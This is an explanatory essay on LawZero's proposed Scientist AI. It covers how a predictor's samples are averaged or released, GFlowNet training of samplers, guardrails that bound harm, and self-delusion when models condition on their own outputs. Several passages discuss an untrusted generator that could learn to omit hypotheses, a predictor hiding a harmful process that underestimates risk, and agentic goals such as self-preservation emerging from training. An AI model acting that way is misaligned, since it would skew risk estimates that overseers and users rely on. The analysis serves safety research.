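# Whether a predictive AI's samples are used internally or released as actions

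## Two destinations for a sample

A predictor is an AI system that takes a question and returns a probability for an answer. Asked whether it will rain in a given city on a given day, it might return 0.05. It can compute this number from samples, which are possible explanations or answers drawn at random, with more probable ones drawn more often. Some AI safety researchers hope that such a system could supply forecasts and scientific explanations without being an agent, which acts on the world to bring about outcomes it favours. Whether this is possible depends partly on how the samples are used.

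Suppose a drug research system samples the sentence "compound C blocks the receptor". The system can use the sentence internally, as one of several hundred hypotheses. It estimates how likely a drug trial would be to succeed if the sentence were true, averages that estimate with those from the other samples, and deletes the sentence. Only the average can leave the system, and a single sample barely affects it. Alternatively, the system can output the sentence to a chemist, who orders compound C and runs the trial. The same computation produces the sentence in both cases, but in the second, patients take a drug because the system happened to sample this sentence rather than another.

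The claim at issue is that using a sample internally is not an action but releasing it may be, so whether a predictor counts as a non-agent depends on where its samples go. Here, "internal use" means that a sample enters a calculation and the system then discards it, so that only the result can get out. "Release" means putting an output where it can affect something outside the calculation, such as a reader, a tool or another program. Release alone does not make a system an agent, since a smoke alarm also changes what people do and hardly anyone would call it an agent.

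### Priors, posteriors and samples

A reasoner who works with probabilities starts from a prior, the probabilities assigned before the data come in. Say that one in ten compounds of this type blocks the receptor. The prior for "compound C blocks the receptor" is then 0.1. Now a laboratory test of compound C comes back positive, and the test is known to be positive for 80% of compounds that block the receptor and for 10% of those that do not. Bayes' rule weights each hypothesis by how well it predicted the result:

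P(blocks | positive) = (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.08 / 0.17 ≈ 0.47

The new figure is the posterior, the probability after combining the prior with the data. The test raised the probability almost fivefold, but the hypothesis is still slightly more likely to be false than true.

A sample from this posterior will be "compound C blocks the receptor" about 47 times in 100, and the opposite otherwise. Each sample is a plain statement with no probability attached. This does no harm when many samples are averaged, because the share that come out as "compound C blocks the receptor" is about 0.47. But a chemist who reads a single sample cannot tell from it that the odds were close to even.

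### Writing text and returning probabilities

A language model computes probabilities too. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). To generate text, a program draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The text the model conditions on at each step is called its context. A chatbot's output is therefore a string of samples, each added to the context before the next is drawn.

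The two kinds of predictor also assign probabilities to different things. LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025, is developing a predictor of the second kind. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the difference with the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. The predictor would return 0.05, its probability that the statement is true. A language model estimates how likely a sequence of words is to come next, so a sentence that many people repeat gets a high probability whether or not it is true.

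Still, the gap is narrower than it looks. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that a sufficiently good predictor of truth would contain a language model. Given any opening words, one can construct a statement that covers every continuation beginning with a particular token, and ask the predictor how probable that statement is. Repeating this for every token gives the distribution from which a language model draws. They present this as reassurance that their design gives up no expressive power, though they have not tested whether training would achieve it. But if the argument is right, a short program that draws from those probabilities would turn the predictor into a text generator, and the surrounding code is what prevents this.

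### The Scientist AI

All this is part of a design called the Scientist AI. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* as an alternative to the AI agents that the leading companies were building. They worried that training a system to imitate people, or rewarding it for results, can produce goals that nobody specified, including self-preservation. The Scientist AI would explain the world from observations rather than act in it to imitate or please anyone. Scientists could use it to speed up research, including research on how to build still more capable AI safely. It could also serve as a guardrail that blocks an output or action when the predicted risk of harm is too high.

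The names of the parts have changed between papers, but their roles have stayed roughly the same. The 2025 version had a world model that generates theories and an inference machine that answers questions. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a "generator" that explores hypotheses and an "estimator" that assigns probabilities. The later 2026 paper calls the two parts the Explainer and the Predictor. The Explainer proposes sentences worth considering, such as the one about compound C, and the Predictor estimates how likely they are to be true.

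Fornasiere and colleagues allow the generator to produce misleading or even self-serving arguments, as long as a neutral estimator evaluates them. This makes it more important whether a sample is used internally or released as an action, because the hypotheses come from the part of the system that its designers trust less.

Bengio and colleagues describe the process in three stages. In the first, which they call contextualization, software rewrites the raw training data to attach sources to claims. A journal article on compound C is recorded as the fact that certain people wrote certain words on a certain date, while a direct measurement is recorded as a fact about the world. The article's claim becomes a hypothesis to be judged against everything else. They expect such hypotheses to be useful because one fact of the form "compound C has property P" can explain many separate reports by different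 people. They argue for this informally and list it among their assumptions.

In the second stage, a neural network learns to assign probabilities to statements. It can answer directly or average over hypotheses that the Explainer proposes. The third stage is deployment, in which a scaffold of ordinary program code calls the Predictor and selects what to release.

### Three pillars of agency

Fornasiere and colleagues base agency on three "pillars", each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree.

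Affordances are the actions open to a system. A scale can only display weights, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Goal-directedness is the capacity to hold preferences about the world and to favour behaviour that serves them. More exactly, the authors say that a goal-directed agent breaks a symmetry by preferring one outcome to another when all else is equal. A classifier trained only to fit observed frequencies has no such preference, but it would have one if its makers counted errors on one class double. Intelligence, the remaining pillar, covers learning, memory and the ability to draw inferences from knowledge.

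On this account, an entity is agentic to the extent that it has high levels of intelligence, affordances and goals, and removing any one of these substantially lowers the risk. Without affordances, even a brilliant system with firm goals cannot affect anything, and one that has many affordances but no goals has no reason to push in any particular direction. LawZero plans to pursue intelligence while limiting affordances and goals.

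The destination of a sample mostly affects the system's affordances, meaning what it is able to do. A system that only averages its samples can influence the chemist only through the resulting number, while one that prints them can show her any sentence, including one that tells her what to buy. The effect on goal-directedness is less clear, because a system with a built-in preference for compound C could serve that preference by biasing a probability upwards, without printing a sentence.

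Fornasiere and colleagues hold that a language model of human text is not goal-directed as a predictive model. But they note that when a program samples word sequences from it, agentic behaviour often follows by imitation, because the people who wrote the text were agents. Instructions in the context that set a goal make this more likely. On this view, releasing the samples can add something like a goal as well as the means to pursue it, even though the network's weights do not change.

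Bengio and colleagues' 2026 safety argument relies more on how a predictor is trained than on where its samples go. Their central requirement is that training never favours a predictor because of the effects of its released outputs.

### What existed by late 2026

No trained Scientist AI had appeared in public by the end of November 2026. LawZero's research page listed conceptual papers and one experimental study, which tested whether existing language models of 8 to 32 billion parameters can detect disturbances to their own internal activity. The 2026 paper specifies the main parts through requirements that any implementation must meet. It gives no finished algorithm for contextualization. It requires a training objective whose only minimum is the posterior, but leaves the choice of objective open. The network is supposed to start from random weights rather than an existing language model,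 so it cannot start with the abilities of current systems.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the statement accompanying the paper, describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions and proposes experiments to test them.

In July LawZero (2026) announced that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components at scale. In September LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars. Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, reported that the staff of roughly 40 had not settled what the eventual product would be. Their immediate aim was to build a guardrail for other companies' models. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026), LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.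 For now, any claim about how the Scientist AI treats its samples is about a design rather than a working product.

### The prediction and its release

The notation for that design separates computing an answer from giving it. P₀ is the prior, and Dₙ is a fixed dataset of n records. Conditioning the prior on the data gives the posterior, Pₙ = P₀(· | Dₙ). The trained predictor is Q, and Q(y | x) is its estimate of the probability that statement y is true given x, always strictly between 0 and 1. Q is stateless, meaning that its answer depends only on the current question. When the system averages over sampled hypotheses, Q(y | x) is the final average, so the samples used internally do not appear separately in the notation.

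Q̃ (read "Q-tilde") is what the system releases. For each question, Q̃(y | x) is either a number or a mark meaning "no prediction".

Q and Q̃ can differ in value. LawZero gives the example of a user who enters the statement that certain steps will yield at least five grams of a deadly toxin. Q, the estimated probability that the statement is true, is 0.55. The system also estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the scaffold returns "no prediction" as the value of Q̃.

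There is a deeper reason for two symbols. Bengio and colleagues point out that conditioning on data changes beliefs and leaves the world as it was, whereas deploying a prediction can change later events. They therefore treat Q as a function and Q̃ as a set of variables in the world, on a par with rainfall or the outcome of a trial. One can then ask Q about the effects of a release, in the form

Q(a trial takes place | do(Q̃(C blocks the receptor | x) = 0.9))

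where "do" means that someone sets the released value from outside, as opposed to observing it and drawing conclusions about why it took that value. The answer may depend heavily on the number published. The probability that compound C blocks the receptor should not depend on it at all, since publishing a figure does not alter the chemistry. The authors build this asymmetry in: a release can affect only future variables, and it can never be a cause of the records in Dₙ.

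If one symbol stood for both, a forecast that influences its own subject would have to be defined in terms of itself. Separate symbols keep the posterior a single, well-defined number. The circularity then arises only when the scaffold chooses what to publish, because publishing a forecast can change the odds of what it forecasts, which is known as performative prediction. A smaller circularity remains in the language of questions, because every question creates a new fact about what the system released in reply, and one can ask about that fact too. The paper handles this by building the language in levels, starting with ordinary statements, then adding statements about the released answers to questions on the level below, and so on without end.

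The system may also return the Explainer's hypotheses alongside a number, as an explanation. For example, it might print "Compound C blocks the receptor" for the chemist. Q̃ is defined to cover only numbers and the "no prediction" mark, so this kind of release has no symbol.

### The route of a sample

A system can delete a sampled sentence after using it to compute an average, or a program can add the sentence to the context. Nobody outside the system has read it at that point, but it affects what the model samples next. A later sample may suggest a dose of compound C because an earlier one stated that the compound works. If the sentence is then shown to the chemist, she may run her trial and publish the results, which become data. Bengio and colleagues allow such results into training only as ordinary records in a later, larger dataset, for a new training run. The next predictor would then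 learn from a trial that took place because its predecessor happened to sample and print one sentence.

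## Samples averaged into a probability

Suppose the chemist asks how likely a trial of compound C is to succeed. The generator proposes hypotheses about what the compound does in the body. For each hypothesis, the predictor estimates how probable it is and how likely the trial would be to succeed if it were true. A program then averages the success probabilities, giving more weight to the more probable hypotheses, and returns only the average.

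In symbols, let x be the question with its background information, y the statement whose probability she wants, and h a hypothesis. Then

p(y | x) = Σₕ p(h | x) p(y | h, x)

where the sum runs over a set of hypotheses that exclude one another and together cover every possibility. Real questions have far too many hypotheses to list. Monte Carlo estimation replaces the sum with an average over N hypotheses drawn at random from p(h | x):

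p(y | x) ≈ (1/N) [p(y | h₁, x) + p(y | h₂, x) + … + p(y | h_N, x)]

The weights p(h | x) no longer appear, because the more probable hypotheses come up more often among the draws.

Suppose three hypotheses cover the possibilities for compound C. With probability 0.6, it reaches and blocks the receptor, and the trial then has a 0.9 chance of success. With probability 0.3, the liver breaks it down first, which cuts the chance to 0.2. With probability 0.1, it does not act on the receptor but helps patients by another route, and the chance is 0.5. The exact probability of success is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.65.

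A program that draws 100 hypotheses will return an answer close to 0.65. The success probabilities have a variance of 0.6 × 0.9² + 0.3 × 0.2² + 0.1 × 0.5² − 0.65² ≈ 0.10, so their standard deviation is about 0.32. Dividing by the square root of 100 gives a standard error of about 0.03, so roughly two runs in three will return a number between 0.62 and 0.68. Each draw has little influence, since the largest possible change, replacing a 0.9 with a 0.2, moves the answer by only 0.7/100 = 0.007.

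These reassuring figures depend on the number of draws. With ten, the standard error is 0.10 and one draw can move the answer by 0.07. With one draw, the system returns 0.9, 0.2 or 0.5 at random. The standard error also measures only random variation from sampling, so if the predictor's 0.9 is wrong, a million draws will reproduce the mistake.

Averaging also has a safety benefit, which Bengio and colleagues stressed in their 2025 proposal. Two explanations may fit the data equally well while only one of them implies that an action is harmful. A network trained in the ordinary way can settle on the harmless explanation and predict no danger, whereas an average over both still accounts for the possible harm. Fornasiere and colleagues add that the Scientist AI would stop at the average, with no drive to run an experiment to find out which theory is right.

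### Training a network to draw hypotheses

The hard part is drawing hypotheses with the right frequencies. By Bayes' rule, the posterior of a hypothesis is its prior times its likelihood (how well it predicted the data), divided by the total of that product over all hypotheses. One can often calculate the product for a particular hypothesis, but usually not the total. Bengio and colleagues give the example of wet grass. It is easy to say how likely the grass is to be wet if it has rained, but to say how likely it is to have rained if the grass is wet, one must also consider sprinklers, snow and every other possible cause.

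In amortized inference, developers deal with this by training a neural network once, on many questions, to produce approximate posterior samples or probabilities directly. Each new question then needs little computation. The main alternative, Markov chain Monte Carlo, starts a new search through the hypotheses for every question. This can be very slow and can miss whole groups of good hypotheses far from where the search started.

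One way to train such a sampler is as a generative flow network, or GFlowNet. The network builds an object piece by piece (for text, one token at a time), and a formula gives each finished object a score called a reward. The network is trained to produce each object with a probability proportional to its reward. When the reward is the prior times the likelihood, sampling in proportion to it means sampling from the posterior.

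This differs from ordinary reinforcement learning, which maximizes the expected reward. If the three hypotheses about compound C have rewards of 0.012, 0.006 and 0.002, a network that maximizes reward does best by producing the first every time, and a system built on it would give the chemist a probability of 0.9. A network that samples in proportion to reward produces the hypotheses 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, and averaging over its samples gives 0.65.

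Training can teach a network to produce texts in proportion to their rewards without knowing the total reward of all texts. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (Hu, Jain and colleagues, 2023) uses a training loss that compares a text with a longer text that begins the same way. If the longer text has twice the reward, the network should produce it twice as often. The loss divides the ratio of the two production probabilities by the ratio of the two rewards, then squares the logarithm of the result. It is zero when the ratios agree, and the unknown total cancels out.

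*PowerFlow* (2026) reaches the same conclusion in a different way. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between the network's distribution and the target, splits into two terms. The first can be estimated from the network's own samples, and the second is the logarithm of the total. The total does not depend on the network, so training can ignore it.

### The first experiments with language models

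Hu and colleagues tested the method on language models of up to 6 billion parameters, which are small by present standards. They first asked a model for a random whole number between 0 and 100. Before further training, the model strongly favoured some numbers. Standard reinforcement learning rewarded every valid number equally, so the model learned to give valid numbers but kept its preferences among them. After GFlowNet training, the numbers were almost evenly spread, and their divergence from a uniform distribution fell from 3.37 to about 0.0001.

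The main idea was to treat a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, as a hidden hypothesis. The probability of an answer is then a sum over all possible chains, in the same form as the sum for compound C. The reward for a chain is the probability that the original model assigns to the question, chain and answer together.

One task was to decide whether sentences from film reviews stated facts or expressed opinions. For each new review, the trained model sampled ten rationales and produced one answer from each, and the majority answer was used as the prediction. With 10 labelled training examples, this method was right 71.4% of the time, against 64.3% for a model given standard fine-tuning on the same examples. With 20 examples, the figures were 81.1% and 69.1%. With 50, standard fine-tuning was slightly more accurate, at 89.7% against 87.7%. The vote uses the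 samples internally, although each rationale is in the model's context when the model produces the corresponding answer.

Another task was arithmetic with a calculator that could handle only two numbers at a time, so the model had to break each sum into steps. The training problems contained three or four numbers, and the test included problems with five.

| Training method | Three numbers | Four numbers | Five numbers |
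|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 72.1% | 19.6% | 12.8% |
| Reward-maximizing reinforcement learning | 30.6% | 13.7% | 5.6% |
| GFlowNet | 95.2% | 75.4% | 40.7% |

The reward-maximizing model found high-scoring sequences that were useless because they were not valid calls to the calculator. Hu and colleagues attributed this to a flaw in the reward, because the original model could not reliably distinguish good reasoning from bad. A sampler that spreads its draws over many high-scoring chains depends less on any one that scores well by mistake.

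The calculator also shows how easily internal use can become release. Whenever the model sampled an equals sign, another program acted on the text before it. This was harmless because the program could only return a number, but an email program connected in the same way would send emails.

The team also used the method for writing. Given a five-sentence story with the fourth sentence missing, the model sampled a sentence to fill the gap, and that sentence was the final output. Its sentences were closer to the originals than those of an ordinarily fine-tuned model, scoring 0.184 against 0.094 on a standard measure of similarity in meaning. GFlowNet training therefore does not determine whether samples are averaged inside a system or released to readers.

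These results fall short of a posterior over facts about the world. The reward came from a language model's probabilities, so the sampler learned which chains of reasoning had high probability under that model. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that this improves inference but not the model's knowledge, and that it doesn't correct false or badly calibrated beliefs.

Later researchers have mostly used the technique to train models that reason at length. *FlowRL* (2025) trains a model to match the distribution of rewards instead of maximizing reward, to keep long chains of thought from collapsing into a few patterns. *GFlowPO* (2026) uses GFlowNets to write better prompts, and lists other work from 2025 on mathematical puzzles, faster training and finding inputs that make a model misbehave. *GFlowRL* (2026) applies the approach to large language models in mathematics and code, and also tests whether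 training stays stable when the reward is much noisier. This work aims for a varied set of good responses rather than a set of hypotheses weighted by how likely they are to be true. Bengio and colleagues noted in 2025 that researchers had tried samplers of scientific theories only in narrow domains, with theories short enough for a small network to write out.

### Proposing and judging

In the 2026 design of Bengio and colleagues, the Explainer proposes statements but, unlike the sampler described so far, doesn't decide whether they are true. It proposes a few at a time, sometimes in a chain or graph that shows which depend on which, and the Predictor assigns their probabilities. For example, the Explainer might propose "the liver breaks down compound C", and the Predictor might give it a probability of 0.3. The system then draws a truth value for the statement, with a 30% chance of true,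 and the Predictor estimates the trial's chances given that value. The system can repeat this with other sets of statements and average the estimates.

When the Predictor answers directly, the Explainer matters only during training, when the Predictor learns to assign its statements probabilities that help explain the data. The system discards the Explainer's samples here too, but training on them changes the network's weights.

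Fornasiere and colleagues conclude from this division of labour that only the estimator (their name for the Predictor) has to be neutral. They liken the generator to a powerful but untrusted prover, and the estimator to a weak but trustworthy verifier. Research on proof systems has shown that a weak verifier can benefit from an untrusted prover's advice, because the verifier will reject a false proof.

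The comparison holds for judging individual statements. If the generator proposes that compound C cures every known disease, a good estimator gives this a probability near zero, so the statement hardly affects the average. The comparison is weaker for choosing which statements to judge. A proof that passes the check establishes its conclusion regardless of what else the prover might have said. But a probability can be wrong even if the estimator judges every proposed statement correctly, because the generator may have left out something relevant.

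### How the choice of hypotheses moves the answer

Suppose first that the system draws whole hypotheses, as in the original example, and that the generator never proposes one of the three. The other two then share all the draws in proportion to their posteriors.

| Hypothesis left out | Answer with many draws | Standard error with 100 draws |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.03 |
| Blocks the receptor | 0.28 | 0.01 |
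| Broken down by the liver | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| Works by another route | 0.67 | 0.03 |

If the liver hypothesis is missing, drawing more samples does not correct the error. The average converges on 0.84, and the smaller standard error makes this wrong answer look more precise than the right one. Each sample still has very little influence, but the omission affects all of them. A system can therefore limit how much any one sample affects the answer while the generator still affects it greatly.

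The 2026 design is better protected, because it also considers the case in which a proposed statement is false. For any statement h, the laws of probability require that

p(y | x) = p(h | x) p(y | h, x) + p(not h | x) p(y | not h, x)

If the Explainer proposes that compound C blocks the receptor, the calculation is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.275 = 0.65, where 0.275 is the chance of success averaged over the other two hypotheses. If it proposes the liver hypothesis instead, the calculation is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.843 = 0.65. When a predictor's probabilities are perfectly consistent, the choice of statement doesn't affect the answer, so a biased Explainer could waste time but couldn't change the result.

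But such a predictor would not need an Explainer once trained, because its immediate answer would already be 0.65. The Explainer improves answers only when the predictor's probabilities are slightly inconsistent, and in that case its choices affect the result. Suppose the network ignores the liver unless a statement mentions it. For the case in which compound C fails to block the receptor, it considers only the other route and returns 0.5 instead of 0.275. The answer becomes 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74. If the Explainer brings up the liver, the same network gives 0.65. A chemist who runs only trials with at least a 0.7 chance of success would run the trial at 0.74 but not at 0.65, so the Explainer's choice of topic determines whether patients take the drug.

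### Replies and remaining gaps

When a question involves a record that someone made a claim, Bengio and colleagues require the Explainer to include a statement about whether the claim is true. For example, if the question involves a toxicologist's report that the liver breaks down compound C, the Explainer must address whether the liver actually does so. As a similar safeguard, the 2025 proposal gives the system all existing scientific theories as hypotheses to evaluate. Neither measure covers a hypothesis that nobody has thought of yet.

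Their main reply is that the training objective penalizes inconsistent probabilities, so a rationale that sounds plausible but fails to support its conclusion should raise the loss. In the example, the network gives 0.74 by one route and 0.65 by another. Training on both routes would expose the conflict and push the mistaken 0.5 down towards 0.275. But this works only if the liver comes up during training. The Explainer helps choose what comes up, and leaving out a statement creates no contradiction among the remaining ones.

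Extra draws reduce the random error, and extra training should bring the predictor closer to the true posterior, but the search for hypotheses may still miss some. Bengio and colleagues compare this search to finding every mountain in the world with only an altimeter. A climber can guess from known terrain where other peaks might be, but can't be sure of having found them all without visiting every spot. The accuracy claims in the 2026 paper hold in the limit of unlimited data and computation, and the paper leaves the size of the error at a realistic budget to future work. In the meantime, it recommends wide safety margins and giving no answer where uncertainty is large. Those precautions depend on the system detecting its own uncertainty, and a missing hypothesis can make it look more certain than it should be.

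So LawZero's claim seems right about false statements but too strong about selection. A generator can safely propose nonsense if the predictor recognizes it, but it can't safely leave out one kind of hypothesis systematically, at least while the predictor is imperfect. The 2026 paper defines Q to include any averaging over the Explainer's proposals, so its requirements for training Q should also apply to the Explainer wherever those proposals affect the probability. Otherwise, an Explainer trained on the effects of its output could learn which hypotheses to leave out.

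### When one hypothesis sets the number

A single hypothesis has little influence on an average, so some guardrails may need a different calculation. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, imagine a committee whose members hold different theories, all equally compatible with the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' estimates of an action's risk, it may approve something dangerous when the correct member is in the minority. Using the highest estimate prevents this, because the true risk cannot exceed it.

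A guardrail that took every theory into account, however implausible, would block almost everything. The 2024 paper therefore ranks theories by posterior probability and keeps a theory only if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. The guardrail then uses the highest risk that any of the kept theories predicts. Suppose that the event in the compound C example were a harm and that α were 0.2. The blocking hypothesis would stay, and so would the liver hypothesis, since 0.3 is a third of 0.9. The last hypothesis would be dropped, since 0.1 is a tenth of the total. The guardrail would report a risk of 0.9, compared with an average of 0.65.

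Bengio and colleagues tested both approaches in a simulated game. An agent chose among ten options up to 25 times, and any payoff above a set level caused an explosion that ended the game. Over 10,000 games, a guardrail based on the average prevented every explosion when its risk threshold was very low, but allowed many at higher thresholds. The cautious rule with a low α rejected almost every action, so the agent caused few explosions and earned little reward. At moderate values of α, the rule performed much like the guardrail based on the average.

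With the cautious rule, one hypothesis sets the released number. If the generator fails to propose the blocking hypothesis, the reported risk falls from 0.9 to 0.5, however many other hypotheses the system considers. Averaging limits each sample's influence. A guardrail that looks for the worst plausible case gives up that limit so that a mistaken majority can't outweigh a correct hypothesis. It also depends more on the generator finding alarming hypotheses, and the paper lists searching for them efficiently as an open problem.

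### Hypotheses about someone's plans

Many questions are partly about people, so some samples will describe agents and their goals. Suppose the laboratory asks how likely its stock of compound C is to go missing this month. One of 100 sampled hypotheses is "the night manager plans to steal the stock and has copied the key". The predictor estimates that the stock would go missing with probability 0.8 if this were true. The program adds 0.8/100 = 0.008 to the average and deletes the hypothesis.

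The system uses the manager's plan to work out what will probably happen, but it doesn't carry out any of the plan's steps, such as copying a key or moving a box. It treats the manager's goal as a fact about the manager, just as it treats the liver's chemistry as a fact about the liver. By contrast, a language model that imitates the manager by continuing the manager's own messages writes the next message in the scheme, and if a program sends that message, the scheme moves forward.

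Bengio and colleagues make the same point about the posterior as a whole, which can contain models of malicious agents without itself being a malicious agent. They add that such hypotheses ought to make a guardrail more careful. A predictor that gives weight to the manager's possible plan assigns theft a higher probability, so the laboratory can change the lock. A generator that left out unpleasant hypotheses about people would make the forecast less safe.

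Because the predictor is stateless, a plan it samples is gone when the next question arrives, unless a program has left it in the context. If a user asks for a plan, however, the system releases the whole plan as its answer. Bengio and colleagues warned in 2025 that choosing plans for their high probability of success could resemble maximizing a reward, and could bring back some of the dangers of agents even though nobody had trained the system on a reward.

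Even if its samples are deleted, a biased predictor can still do harm through the probabilities averaged from them. Bengio and colleagues consider the possibility that the predictor's weights contain a hidden harmful process, which gives plausible explanations while underestimating the risk of harm on many related questions.

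## Samples added to the model's own context

When a program generates text from a language model, it adds each token it draws to the context for the next one. Suppose the text so far is "Compound C fails because of enzymes in the", and the model gives "liver" a probability of 0.7, "gut" 0.2 and "kidneys" 0.1. In one run out of five, the program draws "gut". The model then computes every later probability from a text that contains "gut" but no record that "liver" was more than three times as likely.

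If the program always draws at the stated probabilities, its chance of producing a particular text of T tokens is

p(x₁, …, x_T) = p(x₁) p(x₂ | x₁) … p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

This is also the probability that the model assigns to the whole text, so a sampled text is a fair draw from the model's distribution over complete texts. Over many runs, each text therefore tends to appear in proportion to its probability, but this doesn't establish what anyone may conclude from a single run.

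### Supposition, evidence and choice

In the example with three hypotheses, the sentence "the liver breaks down compound C" has a probability of 0.3. If the model samples it and a program appends it to the model's context, later steps can treat it in three ways.

If the model treats the sentence as a supposition, it works out the trial's chances in a world where the liver does break down the compound, and a program weighs that branch of the calculation against others. If the model treats the sentence as evidence, it counts like a report from someone who has studied the compound. If such a person would write the sentence 80% of the time when it is true and 10% of the time when it is false, Bayes' rule raises its probability from 0.3 to 0.77. If the model treats the sentence as its own choice, the sentence shows only what the program happened to draw, and no probability about the compound changes.

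| Treatment of the sentence | Probability that the liver breaks down the compound | Probability that the trial succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Supposition, inside its branch | 1 | 0.20 |
| Evidence from an informed person | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| The model's own choice | 0.30 | 0.65 |

Which treatment a model applies depends on what training has taught the network to compute from text in each position, not on the procedure for generating text.

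### One chain and the average

Reasoning from sampled suppositions is sound as long as the results are averaged over the possible suppositions. A chain of reasoning may contain several suppositions, such as "the liver breaks down compound C" and "so little of it reaches the receptor", followed by a verdict. The model samples each supposition given the earlier ones, so the chain is a sample from the joint distribution of suppositions and verdicts. If the verdict is also sampled, as either "success" or "failure", about 65% of a large number of chains will end in "success".

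One chain gives the probability for the branch it sampled, not the average over branches. In the liver branch, the trial has a 0.2 chance of success. If the program leaves the liver sentence in the context, the chemist can ask a hundred times in that conversation and get 0.2 each time, and the agreement may reassure her. A hundred separate conversations, each with its own draw, would give answers that average about 0.65. The model's suggested doses and follow-up experiments will also assume that the liver destroys the compound, although there is a 70% chance that it doesn't.

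In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues planned to require that the statements in an explanation fit together, as measured by their joint probability. This would catch a chain that contradicts itself, but the liver chain has no contradictions, so the requirement would not bring its answer any closer to 0.65.

### The two boxes

Mistaking one's own choice for evidence is harder to spot, because the same calculation is correct when someone else made the choice. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues analysed this mistake with a game in *Shaking the foundations* (2021). One of two boxes, with equal probability, holds a prize, and the other holds a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is picks a box, and a model learns from many records of the expert's games.

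Suppose the expert picks the prize box 90% of the time. If the model watches the expert pick box 1, it should infer that the prize is probably there:

P(prize in 1 | expert picks 1) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

Now the model plays in the expert's place, without the expert's information. It gives each box a probability of 0.5, since the expert picked each equally often, and the program draws "box 1". If the model conditions on this pick as it did on the expert's, it arrives at 0.9 again. It would have arrived at 0.9 for box 2 if the program had drawn "box 2". But a random draw reveals nothing about the boxes, so the right answer is

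P(prize in 1 | do(pick 1)) = P(prize in 1) = 0.5

In the records, the pick was informative because the prize's location influenced it. Setting the pick from outside, as "do" indicates, removes that influence. The expert in the original paper never errs, so the model there assigns probability 1 to finding the prize, when the actual probability is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

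Among all the games the model might invent in which an informed expert picks box 1, the prize is in that box in 90%, so the figure of 0.9 is correct for a story. The error is applying that figure to a real box that no informed expert has picked. The same error can arise with a sentence like "Compound C blocks the receptor". Pharmacologists usually write such a sentence after seeing a test result, so in their papers it is good evidence that the test was positive, but a model that samples the sentence has not run a test.

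Frequencies alone can't show which calculation applies, because working out the effect of an intervention requires knowing what causes what. If a host waited for the pick and then put the prize in the chosen box 90% of the time, the records would look identical, but picking box 1 would now make the prize likely to be there.

### Five arms and a wrong favourite

The mistake can reinforce itself over many rounds. In a second example from the same paper, a gambler can pull one of five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows which arm is best pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The model imitates the expert without knowing which arm is best, so it starts by giving each arm a probability of 0.2.

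Suppose it pulls arm 3 first. The table gives the probability that arm 3 is the best one, after seeing whether it pays.

| Treatment of the model's own pull | Arm 3 pays nothing | Arm 3 pays out |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 0.33 | 0.82 |
| Intervention | 0.08 | 0.43 |

When the model treats its own pull as evidence, a failure raises the probability of arm 3 from 0.2 to 0.33, because the pull outweighs the failure, and the model becomes more likely to pull arm 3 again. Ortega and colleagues simulated three runs of twenty rounds with each method. When the model conditioned on its own pulls, it settled on the wrong arm in two of the three runs. When it treated its pulls as interventions, it tried more arms early on and pulled the best arm in at least four of the last five rounds of every run. They conclude that a system can learn only from the effects of its actions, not from the actions themselves.

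### Training a model to discount its own choices

Nothing goes wrong if the context already contains whatever the expert knew. If someone tells the model where the prize is, its own pick adds no information, so conditioning on the pick and intervening on it give the same answer. According to the paper, the difference between the two should be small when the rest of the context is informative enough and large when it is sparse or ambiguous.

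In conversation, the hidden variable is what the person knows or intends. The person's words are evidence about it, but a model trained only to continue text wrongly treats its own words as evidence too. The paper opens with an imagined fast-food assistant that says the menu is cheeseburgers, accepts the correction that it is tacos, and goes back to cheeseburgers at the next question.

Ortega and colleagues propose a change to training that they call counterfactual teaching. The model predicts what the expert will do, then samples its own action, which the program adds to the model's memory. The expert, who has seen the hidden facts, then reveals what they would have done. Training penalizes the model for giving the expert's action a low probability, whatever action the model took. For observations, such as what is in the box, they use ordinary prediction error. In the two-box game, the model's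 own pick finds the prize in half of the training rounds, so the model learns to give the prize a probability of 0.5.

This requires an expert who can respond to whatever the model does. A fixed set of recorded games isn't enough, because if the expert picked box 2 in a record and the model picks box 1, the record doesn't show what happens next. Switching to another record that begins with box 1 doesn't help, because the prize may have been somewhere else in that game. More data doesn't solve this, and the paper leaves it as an open problem. The paper also treats a token produced by the model and the same token from another source as different symbols, which increases the number of possible histories to learn. With three tokens of two possible values each, that number rises from eight to 64.

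Most text on the web is a fixed record written by people who left out some of their reasons. A model trained only to continue such text would probably treat its own output as if an informed person had written it. Later training on conversations could correct this, since a chat program marks which turns belong to the model, but experiments are needed to show whether it does.

### Errors that lead to more errors

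*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then supported it with a false claim. When the models were shown these claims separately, without the wrong answer in their context, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 identified 87%.

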